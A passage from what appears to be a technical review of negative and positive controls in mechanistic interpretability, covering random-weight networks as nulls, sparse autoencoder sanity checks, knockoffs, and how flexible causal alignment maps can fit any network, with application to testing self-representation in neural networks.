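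The builder would also need to record what each component represents, because InterpBench's labels identify only the components and connections in the circuit. The benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds this information by tracing each component back to a variable in the original program. To get enough controls, a builder could train many networks on each program, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* did with two to six layers and two to eight heads. Many attempts may fail, though. When Tan and colleagues trained networks on 30 programs from TracrBench, 21 didn't reproduce their program's behaviour.

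InterpBench assigns each variable to a whole attention head or MLP, whereas a trained network can keep several variables in one component, as different directions in its activations. A more realistic control would therefore assign d and m to subspaces, which are sets of directions within the same list of activations. If P is the projection onto the subspace for d, and h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs, the swap becomes

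h = h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

This replaces only the part of the activations in d's subspace. The strictness loss would then cover every direction outside the subspaces for d and m. Gupta and colleagues suggest this kind of training as future work, partly to evaluate distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues use to look for the directions that hold a variable.

Researchers already use DAS on language models, where a poor score is hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues used it to look for a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. At the best layer, interchange intervention accuracy was 35 per cent in Gemma-2 and 65 per cent in Llama-3.1. DAS may have missed the variable, or the models may add in some other way. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* found that its own method and DAS perform equally well with the same data and training budget,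 but such comparisons don't settle the question, because two methods can make the same mistake. If the subspace were known, an experimenter could measure how far the directions DAS finds are from the true ones.

Subspace training would still keep the monitor and its target separate, because the losses require that changing m leaves d alone. The builder could impose the integration that a same-order theorist wants only by having the network imitate a different causal model, in which the pair together does something that neither part can do alone. This model wouldn't have to come from Tracr, since Gupta and colleagues wrote the circuit for the language task by hand. But the same-order theorist would first have to say what the integrated pair does.

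## Random networks as negative controls

Semi-synthetic transformers take a lot of work to build and check, whereas a network with random weights needs no training, so an experimenter can generate as many as the test requires. Because such a network has learned nothing, any test result that shows learned structure in it is a false positive.

### The dead salmon and the random transformer

A dead salmon served as a negative control for brain imaging in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers were concerned about the number of tests in a typical analysis. A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 130 voxels would pass even in a dead fish. Once the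 researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active clusters remained. *Go Figure*, an article on how neuroscientists present images, complains that people often cite the study as proof that brain imaging is unreliable, when its only message was that researchers should make this correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5 per cent significance level, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with some success.

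The salmon and the random transformer call for different remedies. The salmon's brain received no information about the photographs, so everything the analysis found was noise, and a stricter threshold removed it. A random transformer does receive the text, and its weights change how the words are represented without erasing them, so a probe can still learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe may beat guessing by a wide margin, on plenty of data and with no statistical error, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

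### Comparing a network with B random ones

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The experimenter chooses a test statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it on the trained network. The experimenter then randomises the weights B times and repeats the whole analysis on each random network, including training a new probe. The p-value is

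p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

The extra 1 counts the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference to T, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

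This minimum matters when an experimenter runs many tests. The version of BERT in these experiments has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for testing each one is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 12. That gives 0.0042, and no layer's p-value can be that low with fewer than 239 random networks.

The minimum p-value is a bigger problem when each draw requires a training run. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning changes a language model's internal features more than those features vary between fine-tuning runs. In one model, the gap between the original and the fine-tuned versions exceeded the average gap between fine-tuned versions by 17.8 standard deviations. But with only four runs, the p-value could not fall below 1/5, even though comparing the runs in pairs gives six distances.

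*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | None |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Clearly by the final layers |

In the sentiment experiment, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, so the choice of comparison reversed the conclusion. In the part-of-speech experiment, much of the information is in the words themselves, since "the" is almost always an article, and it remains after passing through random layers. The result therefore doesn't mean that the other layers lack this information. In the experiment on places, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers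 that represent the tokens at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers scored clearly higher than the random ones.

These comparisons don't measure a false positive rate, which would require a fixed rule for flagging a network and a count of how many random networks it flags. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such counts for a rule that decides whether a proposed mapping between the activations of two networks is correct. The rule accepted 12 of 20 false mappings between language models, a false positive rate of 0.60, and 12 of 15 between protein models. These errors occurred because the rule accepted a mapping if either of two scores was high, and one of them, a standard similarity measure, compares the two sets of activations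 without using the mapping. Randomly rotating a correct mapping ruined it but left that score unchanged. Adding an intervention test, which checked whether a disturbance carried across by the mapping had matching effects in both networks, eliminated the false positives and kept all the genuine mappings.

### What each null rules out

Statisticians call the comparison case a null. Full randomisation produces one kind of null, and experimenters can choose others to rule out particular explanations of a high score.

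| Null | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels the probe learns from | Chance matches between labels and activations |
| Randomise all weights, including the embeddings | The architecture and the input text are enough |
| Randomise the layers but keep the trained embeddings | The embeddings already contain the information |
| Reinitialise one block of layers | The rest of the trained network is enough |
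| Use networks trained on other tasks | Any training would have had this effect |

For a language model's reports about itself, a comparable control is a classifier that sees only the input.

Shuffled labels can be much too weak as a control. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied networks trained to solve equations from physics, which take a position and a time as input. Such networks compute smooth functions of position and time whether or not they have been trained. Shuffling a physical quantity across positions and times makes it jagged and hard to predict, so probes recovered every real quantity they tried much better than its shuffled version. They instead used 20 other networks as controls, five untrained and 15 trained on different equations. A probe recovered one term of the Burgers equation from the network trained on it with an R² of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect.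 For 95 per cent of the control networks, the score was below 0.08. This is good evidence that the network learned something specific to its equation.

A null must also match the real case in every respect except the one under study. When Mahale compared only circuits of similar size, the circuit analyses disagreed 27 per cent of the time and random circuits 42 per cent. With sizes mixed, the analyses disagreed 73 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for random circuits with the same mix of sizes, so they looked less stable than chance. Large random circuits inflate agreement because they touch every component of the model and so always support the same claim.

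An experimenter who isn't sure which null is right can require a result to beat all of them. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) does this by setting the threshold at the highest of the nulls' 95th percentiles. This guards against choosing a convenient null, but it covers only the nulls the experimenter thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

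Researchers often look for concepts inside a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, researchers use a language model to write an explanation of each one from the passages that activate it most strongly. A language model then uses the explanation to predict whether highlighted words in other passages activate the latent. More accurate predictions give the latent a higher interpretability score.

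Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this procedure on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
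- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

For each autoencoder, 100 latents were scored by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while those for the version that received noise stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Trained and random models were also closer to each other than to the noise version on measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations.

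The random versions scored well without any learned layers, but the noise version did not score well despite having all the trained weights. A given word always enters the random versions in the same form, whereas it enters the noise version in a different form each time. The score therefore seems to depend more on consistent input than on anything the layers have learned.

One latent from a random model responded to the word "small". Its explanation, which mentioned adjectives describing size, was reasonable, but the latent only detects a word. A latent from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but mostly stayed low in the random models. The average score does not show that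 some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks score well. Language may already be sparse, with each passage involving only a few of many possible concepts. If an input is x = Dz, where z lists the few active concepts and D maps them to the input vector, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same few concepts along new directions. Random layers may also make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both in small experiments but didn't determine which matters more.

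They conclude that the scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely comparing them with scores from random models. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. Earlier work found clear differences between trained and random transformers on chess games and in one-layer language models, so the result depends on the data and the size of the model.

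Randomising the autoencoder instead gives a similar result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on the activations of ordinary language models. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. In one version, the autoencoder's directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which left considerable room to learn.

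Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features but explained about 71 per cent of the variance. If the features had been unknown, researchers could have mistaken the high explained variance for evidence that the autoencoders had succeeded.

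A test can also reject every null and still lead researchers to conclude too much. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a rule that accepts a latent as standing for a concept if it is active on that concept over four times as often as expected. The rule rejected all 16 nulls, which included random directions and scrambled latents. But when the experimenters removed accepted latents from the model, only 45 per cent of them affected predictions of their own concept more than other predictions, compared with 0.5 per cent of matched controls. So the rule detects something real, but on this evidence, passing it is not enough to show that a latent has the specific effect expected from its label. The true share may be higher than 45 per cent, because the removal test could miss real effects.

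### A positive control below the null

A test can also fail because it cannot detect anything, and running it on a random network does not reveal this. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case from research on how language models refuse harmful requests. The question was whether the activation direction associated with refusal lies inside a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions associated with moral content. The test projects a direction onto the subspace and measures the fraction of its length that remains.

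Reblitz-Richardson checked the instrument by applying it to moral directions that should have scored high. At the position in the text where the model OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Random directions, drawn as a null to vary in the same way as the model's activations, had a 95th-percentile score of 0.557. Since the instrument could not distinguish moral directions from random ones, a low score for refusal would not have been evidence that refusing has little to do with moral content.

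The cause was that activations at this position vary in very few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measures this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over n directions, PR equals n. Here it was 14.7. A random direction in a space of n dimensions typically keeps about √(3/n) of its length when projected onto three of them. With 14.7 dimensions this is 0.45, right in the middle of the positive control's range. In a space of 4,000 dimensions it would be about 0.03, and a score of 0.45 would be striking.

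Interventions also need random controls. Reblitz-Richardson cited a result in which pushing Llama-3.1's activations along a direction for harmfulness flipped 23 per cent of its replies between refusing and complying. In a later run that included 20 random directions of equal length, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while some random directions flipped well over half of the borderline ones. A flipped reply was therefore poor evidence that the direction was related to harm.

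Reblitz-Richardson also proposes flagging any position with an unusually low participation ratio as unsuitable for this instrument. This flagged a usable position in one of the study's four models, where the moral directions scored 0.53 and the null 0.48, but nobody has measured how often that happens. The study includes only failures that someone caught, so it can't show how many the checks missed.

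For self-representation, a positive control of this kind could be a monitor that the experimenter adds to the same layer of the same network. If the test can't find that monitor, its failure to find others is not evidence that there are none.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

An experimenter who searches thousands of latents for ones that track the network's own state faces the salmon problem again. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses it with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every latent its own negative control. A latent's knockoff is an artificial variable that correlates with the other latents just as the original does, but is generated without using the labels.

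Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs together. Each latent's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent with nothing to add about sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below −t therefore estimates how many useless latents have scores above t. The method selects latents above the smallest t for which

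(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

It selected 129 latents, so at most 11 other latents can have scored below −t. The 0.1 limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are useless. Enkhbayar could not measure the false positive rate, the share of useless latents that are selected, because no latents were known to be useless.

The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latents are often exactly zero and, in the usual designs, never negative. It is unclear how much this weakens the guarantee. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 per cent of the latents carry no relevant signal.

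Knockoffs would not have prevented the mistake with random transformers. A latent that responds to "awful" in a random network helps predict sentiment, so it should beat its knockoff. The method protects against chance associations, but the experimenter still needs a random network to tell whether training produced the association.

### Feedback in random networks

Random weights remove learned function but leave the wiring in place, and the wiring can include loops. Take two units that feed back into each other with weights picked at random:

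h₁′ = 0.5h₁ − 0.3h₂

h₂′ = 0.8h₁ + 0.2h₂

If the units start at 1 and 2, their next values are −0.1 and 1.2. A linear probe can recover unit 1's previous value as 0.59h₁′ + 0.88h₂′, which gives 1, apart from rounding. The same formula works from any starting state. A similar formula exists for almost any random weights, because a random square matrix almost always has an inverse. The network's state is therefore a complete record of its previous state, although nobody trained the network to keep one and neither unit is a monitor.

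A random recurrent network is a doubtful negative control for reflexive structure because its wiring lets its past state affect what it computes next. It is a clear negative control only for learned self-monitoring.

Using such networks as a null doesn't prevent mistaking feedback for self-representation either. Suppose a trained network uses its loops to remember a number it needs for a task, and noise disturbs its units. It will probably keep a better record of its own past than any of 20 random networks, which gives a p-value of 0.048. This result would be correct evidence that training improved the record. But the network is only remembering a number for its task, and the comparison with random networks can't distinguish this from self-monitoring.

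The five compiled networks that compare two letters raise the same difficulty. The probe that reads d from m flags the reporting network and three of the negative controls. With only four possible inputs, a random network might pass too, since four random numbers separate the matching pairs from the others one time in three. With longer inputs, random networks would rarely pass by chance, and all four flagged networks would score higher than them, so the comparison would remove none of the three false positives. To identify those, an experimenter needs negative controls that also contain a working d and m but use them for something other than a report. Random networks are not necessarily easy to reject even with intervention tests, because sufficiently flexible causal alignments succeed on them as well.

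## Causal alignments that fit any network

Interchange interventions can test a causal model only after someone has decided which activations stand for which variable. Nobody knows this in advance for a trained network, so experimenters usually have an optimiser search for the pairing with the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). With enough freedom, the optimiser can find a pairing with nearly perfect IIA even in a network with random weights.

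### Distributed alignment search

The theory behind these searches is causal abstraction. A causal model H is an abstraction of a network N if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

Here Nᵢ(x) is the state of the whole network on input x under intervention i, and τ translates the network's inputs, states and interventions into those of the causal model.

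Geiger and colleagues built an AND network that fitted its causal model only after they rotated its hidden values by 20 degrees. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically.

1. The experimenter chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. A rotation R, random at first, turns the layer's activations on the base and source inputs into new coordinates.
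3. The coordinates assigned to one variable take their values from the source. The inverse rotation turns the result back into activations, and the rest of the network runs as usual.
4. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's output under the same swap. The network and the causal model themselves stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units and compared three causal models, giving each variable eight dimensions.

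| Variables in the causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Since 0.50 is chance, the network seems to compute in its first layer whether each pair matches, without keeping a separate copy of the first object. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random networks. It failed on small ones, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They concluded that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but that conclusion depends on the map being a rotation.

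### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation becomes an arbitrary reversible function, which they call an alignment map. They proved that some map then aligns any algorithm perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
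- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. This is input-injectivity, and Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely have it, if rounding is ignored.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer that holds them.
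- The network solves the task.

A two-dimensional layer is enough to show how the proof works. If the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the map can send the activations for input 1 to (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the input, and so determines the value of any variable in the algorithm. The first coordinate is assigned to the variable, and the second is left as the spare.

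Now take input 1 as the base and input 2 as the source, so that the swap gives (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so the inverse map can send it to any activations. Since (2, 1) identifies both the source and the base, it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. The inverse map therefore sends it to activations that make the network give that output. There are always enough such activations, because a continuous region of them produces each output, while there are only countably many swaps. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

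If the source and the base are the same input, the swap gives (1, 1) again and changes nothing, so the network must solve the task by itself. For every other pair, the alignment map works like a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

### Linear and non-linear maps in practice

The proof doesn't show that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tried training such maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes, and scored the results on new inputs. Besides hierarchical equality, they used indirect object identification, the task of completing "Mary and John" sentences. The algorithm they tested for this task has a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. They looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

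| Network | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, trained | High in layer 1, much lower in layer 3 | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Hierarchical equality, random | Lower than with a non-linear map | Over 80% |
| Pythia-410M, trained | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Pythia-410M, random | Poor, like the model's own accuracy | Nearly perfect |

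The hierarchical equality results are for causal models that record whether pairs match. With the non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared, which removed the evidence about where the trained network performs the task. The non-linear map also fitted randomly initialized Pythia models of every size. The two smallest never learn the task, and the map fitted them better before training than after.

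The search failed for the causal model that records the first object in hierarchical equality, where IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it didn't exceed 55 per cent even on the training set. The map was probably too small to memorise that many examples.

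The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, because they can't do the task. They can still score close to 100 per cent because randomly chosen base and source inputs are almost never identical. An experimenter can test for this by using the same input as both base and source. Such a swap changes nothing under any reversible map, so a network that can't do the task will give its usual wrong answers.

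### A false self-report

A network that correctly reports on itself can therefore fit a causal model with a variable meaning "I am in state s", even if no part of it monitors anything. In the simplest cases, a rotation is enough to align the network with the model.

In one letter-matching negative control, unit d records whether the letters match and determines the answer but not the report. A second unit, e, also computes from the letters whether they match, without using d. A unit in the next layer copies e and determines the report.

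The causal model has a variable D for whether the letters match, and a variable S that copies D and means "I am in state D = 1". The answer depends on D, and the report depends on S. If the experimenter pairs D with unit d, swapping D reveals the mismatch.

| Swap | Causal model | Network, swapping d | Network, swapping the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D goes from 0 to 1 | Answer 1, report 1 | Answer 1, report 0 | Answer 1, report 1 |
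| D goes from 1 to 0 | Answer 0, report 0 | Answer 0, report 1 | Answer 0, report 0 |

With equal numbers of matching and non-matching inputs, half of all swaps leave D unchanged, so the IIA for d is 0.5. DAS can do better by rotating the two units by 45 degrees to get

a = (d + e)/√2 and b = (d − e)/√2.

On every input d equals e, so b is always 0. Swapping a therefore changes both d and e, which changes the answer and the report accordingly. Swapping S, which is paired with the unit that copies e, changes only the report, as it should. The IIA is now 1 for both variables, so the negative control passes as a network that reports on its own state.

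Although d and e together determine the report, accepting this alignment on those grounds would make "state D" mean only that the network has registered a match somewhere. Any correct report about the letters would then count as a report about the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable.

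The experimenter can rule out the alignment by including test cases in which noise flips d alone. In these cases, the causal model's report follows the flipped value, but the network's doesn't. This disagreement appears without any swap, so no alignment map can remove it. The network no longer solves the task, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this would miss any variable that a network stores in a form no linear map can isolate. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence this way. The direction of the activations encodes each symbol, and their size encodes its position. They know of no such case in a pretrained language model, though one could exist undiscovered.

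Linear maps can also be too permissive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate, and swapping that coordinate makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb. They call the result a parasite feature and prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

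The inert neuron is like a monitor that copies a target but whose output the rest of the network doesn't use. A linear map could combine this monitor with whatever direction drives the report, making the monitor look like the report's source.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a more realistic example in Llama-3.1, using the variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues had failed to align the model with this variable using rotations. A slightly more flexible map, which also stretches or skews two of the rotated dimensions, controlled the model's answers much better. But removing those two dimensions only reduced addition accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for removed parts. The geometry also looked wrong, because the direction that separated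 carrying from not carrying was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The two directions could be lined up for a genuine variable, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

A tighter restriction would limit how much a map can stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares networks using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. A similar limit would exclude parasite features that depend on amplifying a small difference, but would still allow the 45-degree rotation, which preserves all lengths.

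Another approach is to allow any map but penalise complexity. In Pythia-410M, a map with eight layers fitted the algorithm at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own. Simpler maps were therefore enough as the model learned the task. However, nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never resolved the same dispute about probes. They lean towards the linear account of Pythia's behaviour, but say they can't justify that preference formally.

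Changing the test inputs may be more useful than penalising the map. In most of the Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did fairly well. New examples of the same kind aren't always enough, since the random networks for hierarchical equality scored over 80 per cent on new random objects.

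### The rock and the neural network

Philosophers had a similar argument about computation long before DAS. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock counts as performing a computation because anyone can pair the physical states it passes through, one by one, with the computation's steps. John Searle made a similar point about a wall. David Chalmers replied that to perform a computation, an object must have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the computation, including how the parts would behave in circumstances that don't arise.

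The alignments in the theorem meet demands of this kind, since they predict the effect of every permitted swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore consider the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, and they accept the result. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network after a permitted translation. If every translation is permitted, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They think this minimal notion is worth keeping, because anyone who has the translation can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

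They illustrate this with two circuits for hierarchical equality. The first computes whether each pair of objects matches, then compares the two results. The second computes whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. No part of the second circuit records whether the second pair matches, but comparing its two results reveals it. This translation is reversible, so the second circuit also implements the first algorithm.

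The difference matters for predicting new behaviour. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces by the first method, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. She should be able to solve a version with arrows instead of faces, because she only has to feed a new kind of match into the same comparison. If she used the second circuit, we would have no reason to expect this. On this view, a good explanation identifies parts that the system would reuse on new tasks.

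The same standard would help with self-reports. A monitor should keep tracking its target on unfamiliar inputs and under disturbances that the experimenter didn't use to find the monitor. The standard is harder to accept for someone who thinks a state's content is just its causal role in an algorithm. If any alignment is allowed, a large enough network that reports correctly has a state with the role of "I am in state s", and so represents itself. To avoid this conclusion, they have to say which alignments count. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to vary between kinds of system and between tasks.

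### Choosing a limit with known networks

Networks of known structure could help set the limit on how flexible the map can be. The experimenter would fit increasingly flexible maps to a positive and a negative control, and stop before the negative control starts to pass the test.

Sutter and colleagues ran an experiment that could serve this purpose, although they didn't use it to choose a limit. The task was to decide whether (A and B) or (B and C) is true, where each letter means that a pair of objects matches. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts and joins them with "or". The other computes two values, B and (A or C), and joins them with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to impose each algorithm on the second layer of a different network, so each network is a positive control for one algorithm and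 a negative control for the other.

| Imposed algorithm | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "ands", then "or" | Rotation | About 1.00 | About 0.75 |
| Two "ands", then "or" | Non-linear | Nearly perfect | Nearly the same |
| "Or", then "and" | Rotation | About 1.00 | About 0.65 |
| "Or", then "and" | Non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On this evidence, the limit should allow rotations and exclude the ten-layer non-linear map. Trying smaller non-linear maps could give a more exact limit. The limit would also depend on the property under test. The letter-matching network with a false self-report passes even with a rotation, so a test for monitoring would have to specify which unit is d, or disturb that unit, instead of relying on a limit on the map.

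A limit chosen this way may be wrong for an ordinary trained network. Sutter and colleagues trained their networks to represent each variable in a fixed set of neurons, so even the identity map, which doesn't rotate anything, gave a perfect score for the imposed algorithm. Someone calibrating a test on these networks might reasonably allow only that map. In the ordinary network that Geiger and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality, alignments to individual neurons reached at most 0.73 for the causal model with both matches. The perfect alignment appeared only after a rotation, so the calibrated test would have missed it.

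A builder could make the controls harder by hiding the variables behind a known non-linear scrambling. But the builder would then be choosing how complex an alignment must be to find them, so that complexity would not be evidence of how training arranges variables in other networks.

A rule such as "rotations only" also allows much more freedom in a language model than in the small network used to justify it, because a rotation of n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable angles. That is 120 for a layer of 16 units and about 8.4 million for one of 4,096. One way to address this is to calibrate on a randomly initialised copy of the language model, which has the same width and architecture. However, the limit set this way depends on the test inputs. With Pythia, a non-linear map fits the random copy when the names are familiar but fails when they are new.

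## Agents built with a self-model

An experimenter can find a monitor in almost any network if the alignment is flexible enough. Some researchers avoid the search by building agents with a component meant to track the rest of the agent. They know where this component is, what inputs it receives and which parts of the agent use its output. But they train the agents in the ordinary way, so they don't know beforehand what the component will learn to record.

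### A module that summarises the agent

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built small agents of this kind to test theories of consciousness. Each agent moves around a simulated grid and sees a 7 × 7 patch of it. A recurrent layer of 64 units gives the agent a memory, and a workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each makes information available to its other parts. Another module, the self-model, has as its only input 89 numbers from inside the agent: the values of the 64 recurrent units, a 16-number summary of the workspace, scores for the seven possible actions, and two measures of uncertainty. From these it computes a list of 64 numbers called z_self.

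The agent classifies a brief, noisy cue as one of two types by going to one of two zones. On half the trials, it must then state its confidence, from 0 to 1. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer was right and loses one if it was wrong. Lower confidence counts as declining to bet and scores nothing.

Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that always took the correct action. A separate loss trained the confidence output to predict whether the agent's next answer would be correct. The confidence output reads only z_self, while the part that chooses actions reads the workspace directly.

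Phua measured how well confidence tracks correctness with the type-2 AUROC, which compares the confidence of correct and incorrect trials and counts ties as half. Phua tested each trained agent both intact and with z_self replaced by zeros. Over 20 agents trained from different random seeds, accuracy was 88.5 per cent with the self-model and 88.2 per cent without it. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to exactly 0.50, which is chance, in every agent. Phua compares this to blindsight and considers it consistent with higher-order theories, since the agents could still do the task but their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

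### What the wiring guarantees

Setting z_self to zero would have lowered the AUROC to 0.50 whatever z_self contained. The confidence output then receives the same input on every trial, so it always produces the same value, about 0.54. Correct and incorrect trials therefore tie, which makes the AUROC 0.5 by definition. Accuracy could hardly have changed, because the part that chooses actions doesn't use z_self.

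The loss only slightly reduces what the agent earns from wagers. An agent stuck at 0.54 always bets, and at 88.2 per cent accuracy it earns 0.882 − 0.118 ≈ 0.76 points per wager offered. An equally accurate agent that bet only when it was correct would earn 0.88.

A module that reads only the cue and monitors nothing inside the agent would give the same result. Faint cues cause more errors, so the module could learn to give them low confidence and reach a high AUROC. Replacing its output with zeros would reduce the AUROC to 0.50 and leave accuracy unchanged, even though the module had only estimated how hard the cue was to see.

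Phua also replaced z_self with noise or permuted values, and the AUROC again fell to about 0.50. These controls show that the confidence output needs the particular content of z_self, not just an active signal. The cue-reading module would also pass these controls, because noise carries no information about which answers are right.

The 0.92 is the more informative number because the wiring made it possible but didn't guarantee it. It shows that z_self carries information about whether the agent's answer is correct. Although most of the variation in z_self lies along about two dimensions, it predicted correctness better than a principal component summary of the same size, with a 5.1 per cent advantage in AUROC.

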